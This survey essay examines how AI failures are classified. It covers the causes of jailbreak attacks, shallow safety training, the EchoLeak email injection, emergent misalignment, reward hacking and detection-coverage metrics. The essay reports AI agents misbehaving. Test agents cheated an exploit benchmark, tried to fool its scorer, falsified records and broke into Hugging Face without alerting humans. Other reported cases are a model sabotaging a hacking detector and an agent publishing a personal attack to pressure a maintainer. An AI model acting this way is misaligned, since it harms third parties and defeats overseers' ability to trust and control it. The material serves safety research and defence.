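Researchers who classify attacks by cause often disagree about the causes. They disagree, for example, about the suffix attack, an automated search for a meaningless string that makes a model comply when added after the request. Peláez-González and colleagues attribute its success to lack of robustness, while Zhou and colleagues attribute it to implicit patterns and prefix dependency. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) puts attacks that search for a prompt to maximise the chance of harmful output under competing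 objectives, which would include the suffix attack.

Wei and colleagues classify replacing a sensitive word with a synonym as mismatched generalization, but Peláez-González and colleagues classify it as lack of robustness. The two categories are hard to separate because they differ mainly in whether safety training had no examples of a kind of text or too few, and outsiders rarely know what a developer's training data contained.

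### Shallow safety training

Another, more specific candidate cause is shallow safety alignment. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) use this term in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, where they argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's answer.

The probability that a model gives a particular harmful answer is a product:

P(answer) = P(first token) × P(rest of the answer, given the first token)

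Training can make this product tiny by reducing only the first factor. The model then almost never starts a harmful answer, but it may still be very likely to finish one that someone else started.

To see whether this happens, Qi and colleagues compared two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, before and after safety training. They gave both versions the same harmful answers and measured how differently each predicted the next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

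D = Σ P(v) log [P(v) / Q(v)]

Here P(v) and Q(v) are the probabilities that the safety-trained model and the original model assign to token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A value of zero means the two models make identical predictions. The divergence was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones.

Two other experiments support the same conclusion. Without safety training, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. When the researchers began its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%, although the model hadn't changed. When they gave the safety-trained version the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content 42.1% of the time.

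Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training methods lead to this result. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own answers, so if it always opens with a refusal, it hardly ever writes the harmful text that would be penalized. Two later papers give more general explanations. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) traces the problem to a training signal that weakens at later tokens, whichever of the usual methods is used. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, training leaves the later tokens nearly unchanged.

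Qi and colleagues based a repair on this diagnosis. They wrote 256 training examples in which the answer starts out harmful and then switches to a refusal, in many cases after up to 100 tokens. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on these and on ordinary harmless examples, then attacked it in three ways.

| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the first five tokens of the answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
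| Searching for a suffix | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Changing the settings that control how the model chooses tokens | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model remained almost as useful. In a standard comparison with an older model, judges preferred its answers 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

Shallowness also helps explain why people can undo safety training so easily. When Qi and colleagues trained the original Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps, and its predictions for the first few tokens changed most. A training method that held those predictions nearly fixed kept the rate to 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for a full run of ordinary training. The 256 recovery examples protected much less against this kind of attack.

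Researchers still treat shallowness as a problem. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a defence that leaves it in place but replaces the fragile opening refusal. The model first assesses the request, then records a decision that controls the rest of its answer. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, finds evidence in some models that later training changes refusals more readily than knowledge or reasoning, but cautions that this doesn't mean safety as a whole is a filter added at the end.

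### Attacks as symptoms

The argument for classifying attacks by what failed in safety training is that different attacks can exploit the same gap. Blocking one kind of attack can leave that gap open. Anthropic trained Claude v1.3 to refuse role play, for example, and other attacks kept working. Repairing the gap itself should also stop attacks that nobody has listed yet.

Qi and colleagues' experiment is good evidence for this. None of their 256 examples contained a strange suffix or changed the model's settings, but both kinds of attack became less successful. A list of techniques would give no reason to expect that. Still, the suffix attack kept about half its success rate, and the experiment used only one small model from 2023 and no attacks like Base64. If a model doesn't recognise an encoded request as harmful, teaching it to stop partway through harmful answers in plain English may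 not help much.

As a category, mismatched generalization may just mean "whatever training missed". Any successful jailbreak shows that safety training failed to cover something, so almost any attack could fit the category. Outsiders usually can't examine the training data, so the main evidence for a gap in training is often the success of the attack that the gap is supposed to explain. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could only confirm their hypotheses indirectly because the models were proprietary.

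Mismatched generalization is more than a synonym for failure. An attack belongs in the category only if the model has a skill that safety training didn't reach, and researchers can test for that skill separately. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, couldn't read Base64, and the Base64 attack failed on it. But the category is still very broad, and knowing that safety training missed Base64 doesn't tell a developer what else it missed. The resulting advice, "train on more kinds of text", is about as vague as "neutralise data properly", which makes CWE's most abstract entries hard to use.

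Attacks also tend to exploit several failures at once. Wei and colleagues' most successful attacks used both of the failures they identify, and Zhou and colleagues assign more than one type of weakness to 31 of their 43 methods. This makes it hard to know which cause to repair, though having several causes isn't a problem in itself, since illnesses and accidents often have several too. Zhou and colleagues concede that nobody has a principled way to work out how much each weakness contributes to an attack's success, and that researchers can't yet measure some of the quantities in the paper's definitions.

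Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, show how easily this leads to confusion. They attacked gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, by asking for a table of good and bad responses, supposedly for education. This succeeded in one of seven categories of harm. When they also told the model to act as an expert and rate its own confidence, the attack succeeded in five. They interpret this as mismatched generalization, because safety training may have covered each trick separately but not the combination. However, they also list educational pretexts as an example of competing objectives, and they suggest that the combined tasks overload the model's reasoning about safety, which would be a third explanation. The result is compatible with all three, and seven categories are too few to choose between them.

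The most serious doubt is whether causes assigned to an attack after the fact can predict anything. Zhou and colleagues tried to check this with iMIST, an attack published after they had finished collecting papers. It disguises harmful requests as calls to software tools and revises them over several messages. They gave it three of their four labels and noted that these fitted patterns in their survey. For example, attacks that search for a working prompt tend to use repeated messages. But they chose the labels after reading how iMIST worked, and a search usually needs repeated attempts anyway. A real test would use the taxonomy to predict, before anyone tries them, which attacks will work on a model or which defence will stop them.

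Wei and colleagues used their two failure modes to design new attacks, which generally worked better than the existing ones they tested. Qi and colleagues used their diagnosis, shallow safety training, to design a defence. On this evidence, shallow safety training is the more useful category for repairs because it gives developers something specific to change, while the two older failure modes have been more useful for finding attacks.

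### EchoLeak as a training failure

The failure modes describe ways of getting a model to do what it learned to refuse. Copilot's job was to find company information and use it in answers, so there was no obvious refusal to overcome. EchoLeak would count as a failure of safety training only if the model had learned to disregard instructions in retrieved emails. Some models do get this training. According to Shida and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b learned to rank system instructions above user instructions, with third-party text as a separate level.

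If Copilot's model had similar training, mismatched generalization seems the best label. The email's instructions looked like office procedure meant for an employee, while the training examples may have looked more like commands to an AI. One could also argue for competing objectives, since the model had to use the email to be helpful and ignore part of it to be safe. To choose between them, we would need to know how the developer trained the model. Shallow safety training doesn't fit well, because the attacker had no opening refusal to get past.

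Microsoft's classifier is a clearer case of failure to generalise. It could apparently recognise some injected prompts but missed one that never mentioned an AI. However, the classifier is a separate safeguard, so the failure was not in the model's own safety training.

The label suggests training both the classifier and the model on emails whose instructions seem to address a person. This would probably help against similar emails, but it would be hard to get right because real office email is full of instructions to people, which Copilot has to report accurately without carrying them out. Retraining also wouldn't fix the faulty link filter or the permissive browser policy.

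## The case for sorting by the model's disposition

A fifth way to classify failures is by the model's dispositions, or how it tends to act. A model has these dispositions whether or not anyone attacks it, and retraining changes them. Under this scheme, two incidents belong together if the same disposition produced both, even if they look nothing alike.

### One disposition, many acts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives a simple definition that several well-known philosophers have endorsed:

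An object is disposed to M when C if and only if it would M if C were the case.

C is the stimulus and M is the manifestation. Sugar is disposed to dissolve in water because it would dissolve if somebody put it in water. It has this disposition even if nobody ever does.

Some dispositions have more than one stimulus or manifestation. Striking, twisting or shaking a fragile object may make it shatter, crack or splinter, or collapse if it is a house of cards.

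In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that skills, tastes and similar qualities of mind are dispositions. He thought that intelligent capacities in particular are not "single-track". Somebody who knows how to tie a clove hitch uses that knowledge to tie one, teach the knot, criticise another person's attempt, work out what went wrong with a bad one, "and so on indefinitely". Ryle calls the exercises of such dispositions "indefinitely heterogeneous" in a passage that the blog post *Ryle and Behaviorism* (2012) discusses.

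In *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, Daniel Dennett illustrates the idea with a bank statement. The balance expresses what the bank is disposed to do, such as honour payments up to a certain amount and hand over cash at its machines. Written out in full, these dispositions would be "an indefinitely large system of interlocked if-thens".

If one tendency can show up differently in each situation, nobody can finish a list of its manifestations. Suppose a model tends to do whatever will get it a good grade. In a programming task it might write code that passes the tests and does nothing else. In an essay it might flatter the reader, and in a research task it might invent a result. If it has access to the records of its own work, it could also delete its failures from them, a behavior nobody would have listed for a model without that access. Each new tool or task gives the same tendency new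 triggers and new manifestations.

### Misbehaviour without an attacker

Ryle also distinguishes two kinds of explanation. We can explain why a glass broke by saying that a stone hit it, or by saying that it was brittle. Attack catalogues such as ATLAS list triggers, like the stone, so they leave out models that misbehave without being attacked.

In one such case, described by Anthropic (2026), an autonomous AI agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a programming library, and a maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. The problem extends beyond one product. In May 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.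 Some escaped from test environments, and others faked results or tried to hide what they had done.

An analyst can classify some of these incidents in a catalogue by treating the model as the attacker. This works for the acts themselves, since using a stolen password is the same technique whoever does it. But most of the entries ATLAS adds to those from ordinary security describe ways of manipulating or attacking a model, and they don't apply when the model needed no manipulation.

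### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Sorting by disposition is useful only if varied misbehaviour can come from one tendency. The best-known evidence is an experiment that Jan Betley and colleagues published in early 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which means they trained it further on a small, specialised set of examples. In each of the 6,000 examples, a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with security holes without mentioning them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

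Across eight such questions, about 20% of the model's answers were misaligned. These included the claim that AI should enslave humans and dangerous suggestions for a bored user. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment.

When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, training on the same code didn't cause emergent misalignment. So the code alone wasn't responsible, and the model apparently learned something from the assistant's deceiving the user. Another model, fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, accepted far more of them than the insecure-code model did but gave fewer misaligned answers to ordinary questions. Emergent misalignment is therefore different from the failure to refuse that Wei and colleagues' failure modes explain.

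Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with incorrect answers in other subjects, and in models that had never had safety training. They also looked for a cause in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it produces as it processes text. Patterns in these numbers, called features, can correspond to recognisable ideas. The team found several features for misaligned characters, or "personas", and the most influential was for a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made a model misbehave, and weakening it reduced the misbehaviour. In some cases the team could tell from this feature that training was making a model misaligned before the misalignment showed in its answers.

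Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated this kind of analysis on four open models. Strengthening single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting features in misaligned models returned their behavior nearly to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text that matched the features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. One plausible reading is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from human writing, and that a few thousand examples of quiet sabotage are enough to make it imitate the villains.

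### From cheating to worse

Reward hacking is a more natural way for a model to acquire a bad tendency than fine-tuning on bad examples. Reward hacking means getting a good score during reinforcement learning in a way the developers didn't intend, such as making a program exit with a success message before its tests have run.

In work published in November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about several reward hacks, then trained it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that were vulnerable to them. Once the model had learned to hack, its behaviour also got worse on every test of misalignment they used. When they asked it to work on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time, though nobody had trained it to do that.

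When the training instructions were changed to say that hacking was acceptable, the model still hacked in nearly every case, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. A catalogue that recorded only the hack would have put this model in the same category as the one trained on the original instructions, even though the two had acquired very different tendencies.

Reward hacking is a behavior, while reward-seeking is a disposition to do whatever the model believes its grader will reward, whether or not that involves cheating. Reward-seeking is hard to measure because graders usually reward what users want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) gives an example from Python, which has two common ways of building a list. If a model learns that the grader prefers one of them and starts using it, the model may be trying to please the grader, or it may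 have concluded that the user would prefer it too.

To separate the two, they fine-tuned models on invented documents saying that the grader wanted one thing and the users or developers wanted another, then watched which one the models followed. The models were four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that didn't include safety training. The later versions sided with the grader more often, so the disposition seems to have grown during training.

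### How a trait spreads

Training can also strengthen tendencies that nobody rewards. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, to this problem. Suppose a model can give a fixed set of answers. Let z be 1 for an answer that shows some trait and 0 for one that doesn't, and let w be the answer's probability after training divided by its probability before. The trait's average frequency before training is E[z] and afterwards it is E[wz], where both averages use the original probabilities. Since w averages 1, the change is

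E[wz] − E[w]E[z] = Cov(w, z)

The covariance is positive when training favours answers that happen to show the trait. If half of a model's answers are correct, and 60% of the correct ones but only 20% of the wrong ones sound overconfident, then 40% of all its answers sound overconfident. If training then raises the share of correct answers to 90% without changing those two rates, 56% will sound overconfident, although nobody rewarded overconfidence.

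*Trait Hitchhiking* describes a small simulation in which training rewarded only a hidden measure of quality. A trait positively correlated with quality became more common, and a negatively correlated one became rarer. If none of the available answers showed the trait, training couldn't spread it.

More varied training may favour tendencies that help across many tasks, such as seeking reward by working out what the grader will score highly, over tricks that help with only one kind of programming task. If so, broader training could make a model more capable and also give it a tendency that appears in more kinds of situation.

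### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. No human attacker directed them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

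The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a target program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. This was unintentionally impossible for an estimated 30% to 40% of the targets. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave messages for each other on an internal OpenAI system. Around 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated.

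Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed a scorer would check how they had obtained each flag, so they started looking for ways to fool it. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly in the hope of finding out how the scorer worked. OpenAI wasn't using such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

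Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts. About 60% were mainly motivated by understanding or reaching the scorer, and about 30% by finding solutions or records. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. The classifying model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the two models involved in the attack, though it accounted for only about 5% of the agents.

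The agents generally knew they were exceeding their instructions. One reasoned that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". Another refused to take part. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

### What an investigator can learn from each label

The Decoder had reported that the agents' goal was to steal test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues think that learning about the scorer was the more important motive. A technique label would be correct in either case because the techniques are the same, but the motive affects what we should expect the agents to do elsewhere. Agents mainly seeking solutions should give up on a system that has none, while agents trying to fool a scorer may attack anything that could reveal how it works.

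| Question | Help from a technique label | Help from a disposition label |
|---|---|---|
| What should Hugging Face do first? | Revoke the stolen credentials and fix the flaws the agents used | Very little |
| Which other acts are related? | Break-ins by anyone who used the same methods | The agents' attempts to falsify their own records and replace their targets with easier ones |
| What could happen next? | Another attacker may copy the methods | The same model may cheat on an unrelated task |
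| What should OpenAI change? | Permissions, isolation and monitoring | Training, and the use of impossible tasks |

The row on related acts gives the best reason to sort by disposition. Falsifying a record, replacing a target program and breaking into another company would each get a different technique label, but the agents attempted all three for the same purpose and planned much of the work on the same message board. Wijk and colleagues never saw them succeed in replacing a target.

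Better isolation would probably have stopped this attack. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. An agent that tends to look for ways around a scorer will also look for ways around the new controls if they keep it from getting a passing score.

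The agents' exact disposition is harder to identify. They went to great lengths to pass a test, which most obviously suggests reward-seeking, but some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that volunteered for experiments that might end their runs, and whose reasoning mentioned altruism or fairness. Many of these agents believed they had already spoiled their own chances by seeing a flag too early, so they may have thought they had little to lose. One OpenAI researcher offered the simpler explanation that training had taught the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases.

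To choose between these explanations, we would want to know whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, how it arose in training, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. All three questions were outside the investigation's agreed scope, and the investigators couldn't run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated it. Commenters in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* reasonably criticised these limits. The investigation established the agents' actions in impressive detail, but identifying a disposition also requires knowing how they would have behaved in different situations.

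### Classifications of failure without an attacker

Some existing taxonomies already include failures of this kind. In April 2025, Microsoft's AI red team published a taxonomy of failure modes in agentic systems, based partly on tests of Microsoft's own agents. It separates security failures from safety failures, and failures new to agents from those already seen in other AI systems. The safety failures, which can happen without an attacker, include misinterpreting instructions, inventing facts, and pursuing a goal at the expense of a user's safety.

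Most of Microsoft's categories describe what went wrong in the whole system, which makes them useful to system designers. The Hugging Face break-in would fit under insufficient isolation and excessive agency. Both labels are accurate, but they would apply equally to an agent that reached the internet by accident. The taxonomy therefore has a place for failures without an attacker, but it mostly leaves out the model's tendencies.

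*Psychopathia Machinalis*, which Nell Watson and Ali Hessami published in 2025, comes closer to classifying by disposition. It describes 32 dysfunctions in the style of a psychiatric manual, with typical symptoms, possible causes, risks and suggested treatments for each. Examples include confidently inventing plausible falsehoods and being so concerned with a user's feelings that the model stops being honest. The dysfunctions are grouped into seven categories by what they affect, such as a model's knowledge, reasoning, alignment or use of tools.

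A psychiatric diagnosis suits this purpose because it names a lasting condition that can appear differently in different patients. Watson and Hessami stress that they are using an analogy and don't claim that models suffer from mental illness. As in medicine, though, grouping cases by symptoms can hide different causes. Doctors once treated many fevers as a disease, when they were a symptom of several. A list of symptoms for "confident invention" could likewise cover both a model that can't tell what it doesn't know and a model that has learned that graders dislike the answer "I don't know".

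### Hidden, imitated and conditional dispositions

Nobody observes a disposition directly. Ryle writes that it is of "the wrong logical type to be seen or unseen". His example is a clown who trips on purpose. The fall may look exactly like a clumsy man's, and a camera can record it but not the skill. Similarly, a complete log of an agent's actions shows an investigator what the agent did but not its disposition.

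The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways in which behaviour can mislead about dispositions. A glass wrapped in packing material is still fragile, but it won't break when struck because the packing masks the disposition. A filter that blocks a model's harmful answers masks the model's disposition to give them in much the same way. A styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but it seems to be if someone who hates styrofoam tears it apart whenever he hears it being struck.

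EchoLeak is an example of this second kind. Copilot sent company data to an outsider, but this is poor evidence that it tended to leak data, because the outsider's email contained instructions to do so. The relevant disposition was to follow instructions in whatever it read. This disposition would also explain many other injections with different results, so the label is useful, although it applies to nearly every language model in use.

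Context can also change how a model behaves. In one of Betley and colleagues' experiments, a model gave misaligned answers only when a particular trigger phrase was present. After MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their reward-hacking model ordinary safety training based on chat conversations, it behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when working as an agent. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that even without a trigger, emergent misalignment varies considerably from one test question to another.

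One reply is to state the conditions more precisely. Some philosophers say the wrapped glass is disposed to break when struck without its packing. In the same way, we can say MacDiarmid's model was disposed to sabotage when working as an agent. This is reasonable, but each added condition makes the label less useful for prediction. A disposition to misbehave only in Python, on one day of the week, for one user is hardly more useful for prediction than a record of the incident. Zhang and colleagues offer some hope that the unevenness is itself predictable. A model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

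A model can have a disposition to cheat even when the situation deserves more of the blame, just as a glass can be brittle even though it took a stone to break it. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion argued that ExploitGym was a significant cause of the Hugging Face attack, because impossible tasks are a well-known way to provoke cheating. Wijk and colleagues agree that the impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. But the disposition would still matter if OpenAI stopped using impossible tasks in its tests, because users will sooner or later give its agents some by mistake.

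### Explaining too much

A loosely stated disposition, such as reward seeking, can explain any behaviour. An investigator can say that an agent that cheats to pass its own test is seeking reward, that one that sacrifices its own test to help others pass is seeking reward for the group, and that one that behaves perfectly suspects it is being graded. Because no behaviour could count against the label, an investigator who relied on it would learn nothing from the transcripts.

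The remedy is to say in advance what would count against the label. In Højmark and colleagues' experiment, a model that followed the users over the grader when the two disagreed would not count as a reward-seeker. They suggest that the same method could work for other dispositions that are hard to measure because a model may recognise that it is being tested. METR has proposed similar checks for real incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models in similar situations, search the training data for similar behaviour, and remove parts of that data to see what changes.

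Evidence from inside a model also supports sorting by disposition. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the pattern of activations for a "toxic persona" before the model becomes misaligned, then compares its effects with those of randomly chosen patterns. This makes it much more plausible that the persona is a cause of the bad behaviour and not just a description of it. What kind of cause it is remains unsettled. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that harmful fine-tuning may damage a model's ability to keep different characters distinct, and proposes an experiment to test whether a shift towards harmful characters can happen without that damage.

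Ryle would have been wary of this search. He thought that explaining an action by a disposition meant going beyond what we observe to what the person would do in other cases, without looking for a hidden cause. That may be enough for prediction, since someone who knows that a glass is brittle can pack it carefully without knowing any chemistry. But a developer who wants to change a model's disposition needs to know what causes it, just as a glassmaker needs chemistry to make glass less brittle.

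### Acts to watch for

The disposition view is weakest for monitoring. A monitoring system has to raise an alarm at something observable, such as an agent opening a file of passwords, and a disposition such as "seeks reward" is not observable. Its operators therefore still need a list of acts, and ATT&CK is a better source for one than any theory about the model's disposition.

Defenders of the disposition view can reply that a model's written reasoning is observable too, and often reveals a purpose. The agents at OpenAI often wrote explicitly that they wanted to trick the scorer. But even after the event, investigators needed about $400,000 worth of AI processing to analyse the transcripts, and they found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. One LessWrong commenter also worries that, in future, no single transcript will make it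 obvious that agents are coordinating.

A better reply is that knowing the disposition helps decide which acts belong on the list. If OpenAI concludes that its agents were trying to get passing scores, it should watch everything connected to the scorer, including routes that no agent has used yet. If it concludes that they were mainly helping their peers, it should focus more on the channels through which agents can reach each other.

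## Does covering more categories mean better protection?

A security team with a list of acts to watch for will want to know how much of the list it is watching. The usual measure is coverage, the share of a taxonomy's categories for which a defender has a detection or an evaluator has a test:

coverage = (categories with at least one detection or test) / (all categories)

Teams often display ATT&CK coverage as a heatmap, a chart of the framework's techniques with the covered ones in green. Virkud and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which 57% of security professionals used ATT&CK to judge how well their products worked, and they found at least 19 vendors that referred to ATT&CK in their advertising. Staff at a company that assesses cyber risk told the researchers that customers often chose products by advertised coverage and took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure".

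This is a mistake, largely because the words "at least one" in the formula let a technique turn green as soon as a defender can detect one way of carrying it out, however many others there are.

### What the fraction counts

Suppose a catalogue lists ten techniques, each with eight implementations (behaviourally distinct ways of carrying it out). A bank has rules that detect two implementations of every technique. A hospital has rules for only five of the techniques, but they detect all eight implementations of each.

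| | Bank | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques with a detection | 10 of 10 (100%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Implementations detected | 20 of 80 (25%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |

The bank has the greener heatmap, but the hospital detects twice as many implementations. We can't tell from either fraction which is safer. An attacker who knows the bank's rules can still carry out any technique in one of the six ways the bank misses, while one who knows the hospital's rules is limited to five techniques, which may or may not be enough for what he wants.

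Detecting a low fraction of implementations can still give decent protection against an attacker who doesn't know the rules. Most break-ins take several steps, and the defender may only need to notice one of them. If an attack on the bank uses six techniques and the attacker picks an implementation of each at random, the chance that the bank detects at least one step is 1 − 0.75⁶, or about 82%. This assumes that the steps are independent and that somebody acts on the alert. The calculation uses the 25% implementation figure, not the bank's 100%.

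### Three commercial rule sets

To see what real products cover, Virkud and colleagues took the detection rules of Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic as they stood in October 2022 and compared the rules' ATT&CK labels with the 191 techniques then in the catalogue.

| | Carbon Black | Splunk | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules with ATT&CK labels | 867 | 911 | 473 |
| Techniques with at least one rule | 105 (55%) | 100 (52%) | 92 (48%) |
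| Techniques with at least one high-risk rule | No risk scores | 25% | 26% |

The last row uses the vendors' own risk scores, which combine how harmful the activity would be with how likely an alert is to be genuine. Analysts get to low-scoring alerts last, if at all, so a technique that has only low-scoring rules counts as covered but gets little protection in practice. Removing the low- and medium-risk rules halves the coverage of Splunk and Elastic. Carbon Black scores severity but not risk, and counting only its high-severity rules lowers its coverage only to 46%. The vendors score their rules in different ways, so these comparisons are rough.

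The number of rules behind a green box also varies widely. Between 10% and 13% of techniques had a single rule, while Carbon Black had 142 rules for one technique, in which attackers run malicious code through trusted system programs. A heatmap that records only whether a rule exists shows both cases in the same green.

Fifty-three of the techniques had no rule in any of the three products. To find out why, three researchers read MITRE's description of each one. The most common reason, for 21 techniques, was that no effective way to detect them was available, and MITRE said so for 14 of these. Some malware, for example, checks that it is on the intended victim's computer before it runs. A defender could watch for programs that gather information about the system, but harmless programs do this too. Another 13 techniques target infrastructure such as cloud servers, which a product installed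 on office computers can't monitor. Eight take place on somebody else's platform, as when an attacker studies a company's staff on social media.

A product can't be expected to detect an attacker who is reading social media at home. If we count only the 138 techniques that at least one of the three products covered, their coverage rises from 48–55% to 67–76% with no new rules. Virkud and colleagues conclude that full coverage might be harmful, since a vendor could reach it only by adding bad rules. They also point out that vendors leave large parts of ATT&CK uncovered despite a financial incentive to inflate their coverage, which suggests that the vendors don't believe in full coverage either.

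Sigma, a public collection of rules from hundreds of contributors, covered 79% of techniques. The researchers reported Sigma separately because its rules may not all have gone through the same quality checks. Its coverage also dropped when they removed the less critical rules.

### The same threat under different labels

A coverage figure also depends on how people label their rules. Among the 37 threats that at least two products had rules for, there were 19 where no two products shared a technique label and one where the products' labels matched completely. For the criminal group FIN7, the three products used 14 technique labels in total, and none appeared in more than one product.

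Some of this disagreement is harmless, because a criminal group does many things and two vendors may have written rules for different ones. But Virkud and colleagues also found disagreement about identical behaviour. Meterpreter is a tool that lets an attacker control a computer remotely, and one command associated with it would set off rules in all three products. The labels on those rules differ, though all are reasonable. Carbon Black and Elastic label theirs as tampering with access tokens, which Windows uses to track each program's permissions. Splunk labels its rule as use of the command line and modification of a system process.

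In another case, Elastic and Splunk had nearly the same rule for suspicious use of nslookup, a program that looks up internet addresses. Elastic's label implies that the attacker is sending commands to a computer he controls, while Splunk's implies that he is stealing data. An investigator could get a different idea of the attacker's purpose depending on which product the company had bought. The two rules also count toward different categories, so two companies that detect almost the same activity would report different coverage.

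The study shows that the coverage figure can double or halve for reasons unrelated to attackers. It compared labels and didn't measure how many real attacks each product stopped, so it doesn't show that products with more coverage protect people less well, or that coverage is unrelated to protection.

### MITRE's reply

MITRE staff already knew about the problem when the researchers presented their results. The biggest misconception they saw was that ATT&CK lists every attack technique, when it includes only what people have repeatedly verified. One staff member argued that inconsistent labels might not be a problem and that the diversity could even be good.

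MITRE's *Get Started*, a guide to using ATT&CK, had long advised against treating the matrix as a bingo card. It tells defenders not to aim for 100% coverage, because not every technique matters to every organisation. It also tells them not to colour a technique's box green after finding one way to carry it out, since attackers usually have others. It advises looking beyond the matrix too, because attackers may be doing things that nobody has documented.

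Virkud and colleagues accept that experienced investigators can cope with varied labels, and two labels may well describe different sides of the same act. But a coverage figure means little unless everyone counts the same way. The researchers think it would be unfair to put most of the blame on MITRE, because vendors need something to advertise and buyers need a way to compare products. They still ask MITRE to do more to discourage the misuse.

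Procedures are the specific attacks that ATT&CK records as examples of techniques, and detection rules work at that level. The researchers also reject counting procedures instead of techniques, because a technique may have an unlimited number of procedures and ATT&CK lists only the verified ones.

### Implementation coverage and detection quality

MITRE responded in September 2026 with *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026), which describes a way to measure coverage by implementations instead of techniques. Its example is the scheduled task, an instruction to Windows to run a program at a certain time. An attacker can create one with the scripting tool PowerShell, with the command schtasks.exe, by supplying a task definition in a file, or by editing the Windows registry (the database of system settings) directly. The result may be the same, but each route gives a defender something different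 to detect. If a technique has eight known implementations and a company's rules detect two, the company's implementation coverage for that technique is 2/8.

To get the denominator, the project compiled a catalogue of implementations from ATT&CK's examples and from Atomic Red Team, a public collection of small tests that imitate attacks. A language model broke this material down into the steps each implementation requires.

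The project also scores each detection for robustness and precision. A robust detection depends on something the attacker can't easily change. A rule that matches a particular file name isn't robust, because renaming a file takes seconds. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0* has five levels of robustness, from short-lived values at the bottom to activity the technique requires at the top. Precision is how well a detection separates attacks from ordinary activity. An alert for every new scheduled task would be hard for an attacker to avoid, but legitimate software creates such tasks all the time, so analysts would soon ignore it.

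A free calculator computes all three scores from a company's rules. Feffer says two organisations can both show a technique as green "while having dramatically different capabilities behind that box". The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test*, a case study of 144 rules for Windows security logs, also concludes that ATT&CK labels alone don't show how deep or good the coverage is.

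This is a big improvement on the heatmap, and it would have exposed the gaps in the bank's coverage in the example above. But the eight in 2/8 are only the known implementations. If somebody discovers a ninth, coverage drops to 2/9 even though the company's defences haven't changed. For scheduled tasks this seems tolerable, because Windows offers a limited number of ways to create one and new ones are presumably infrequent.

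### Six cells out of twenty-four

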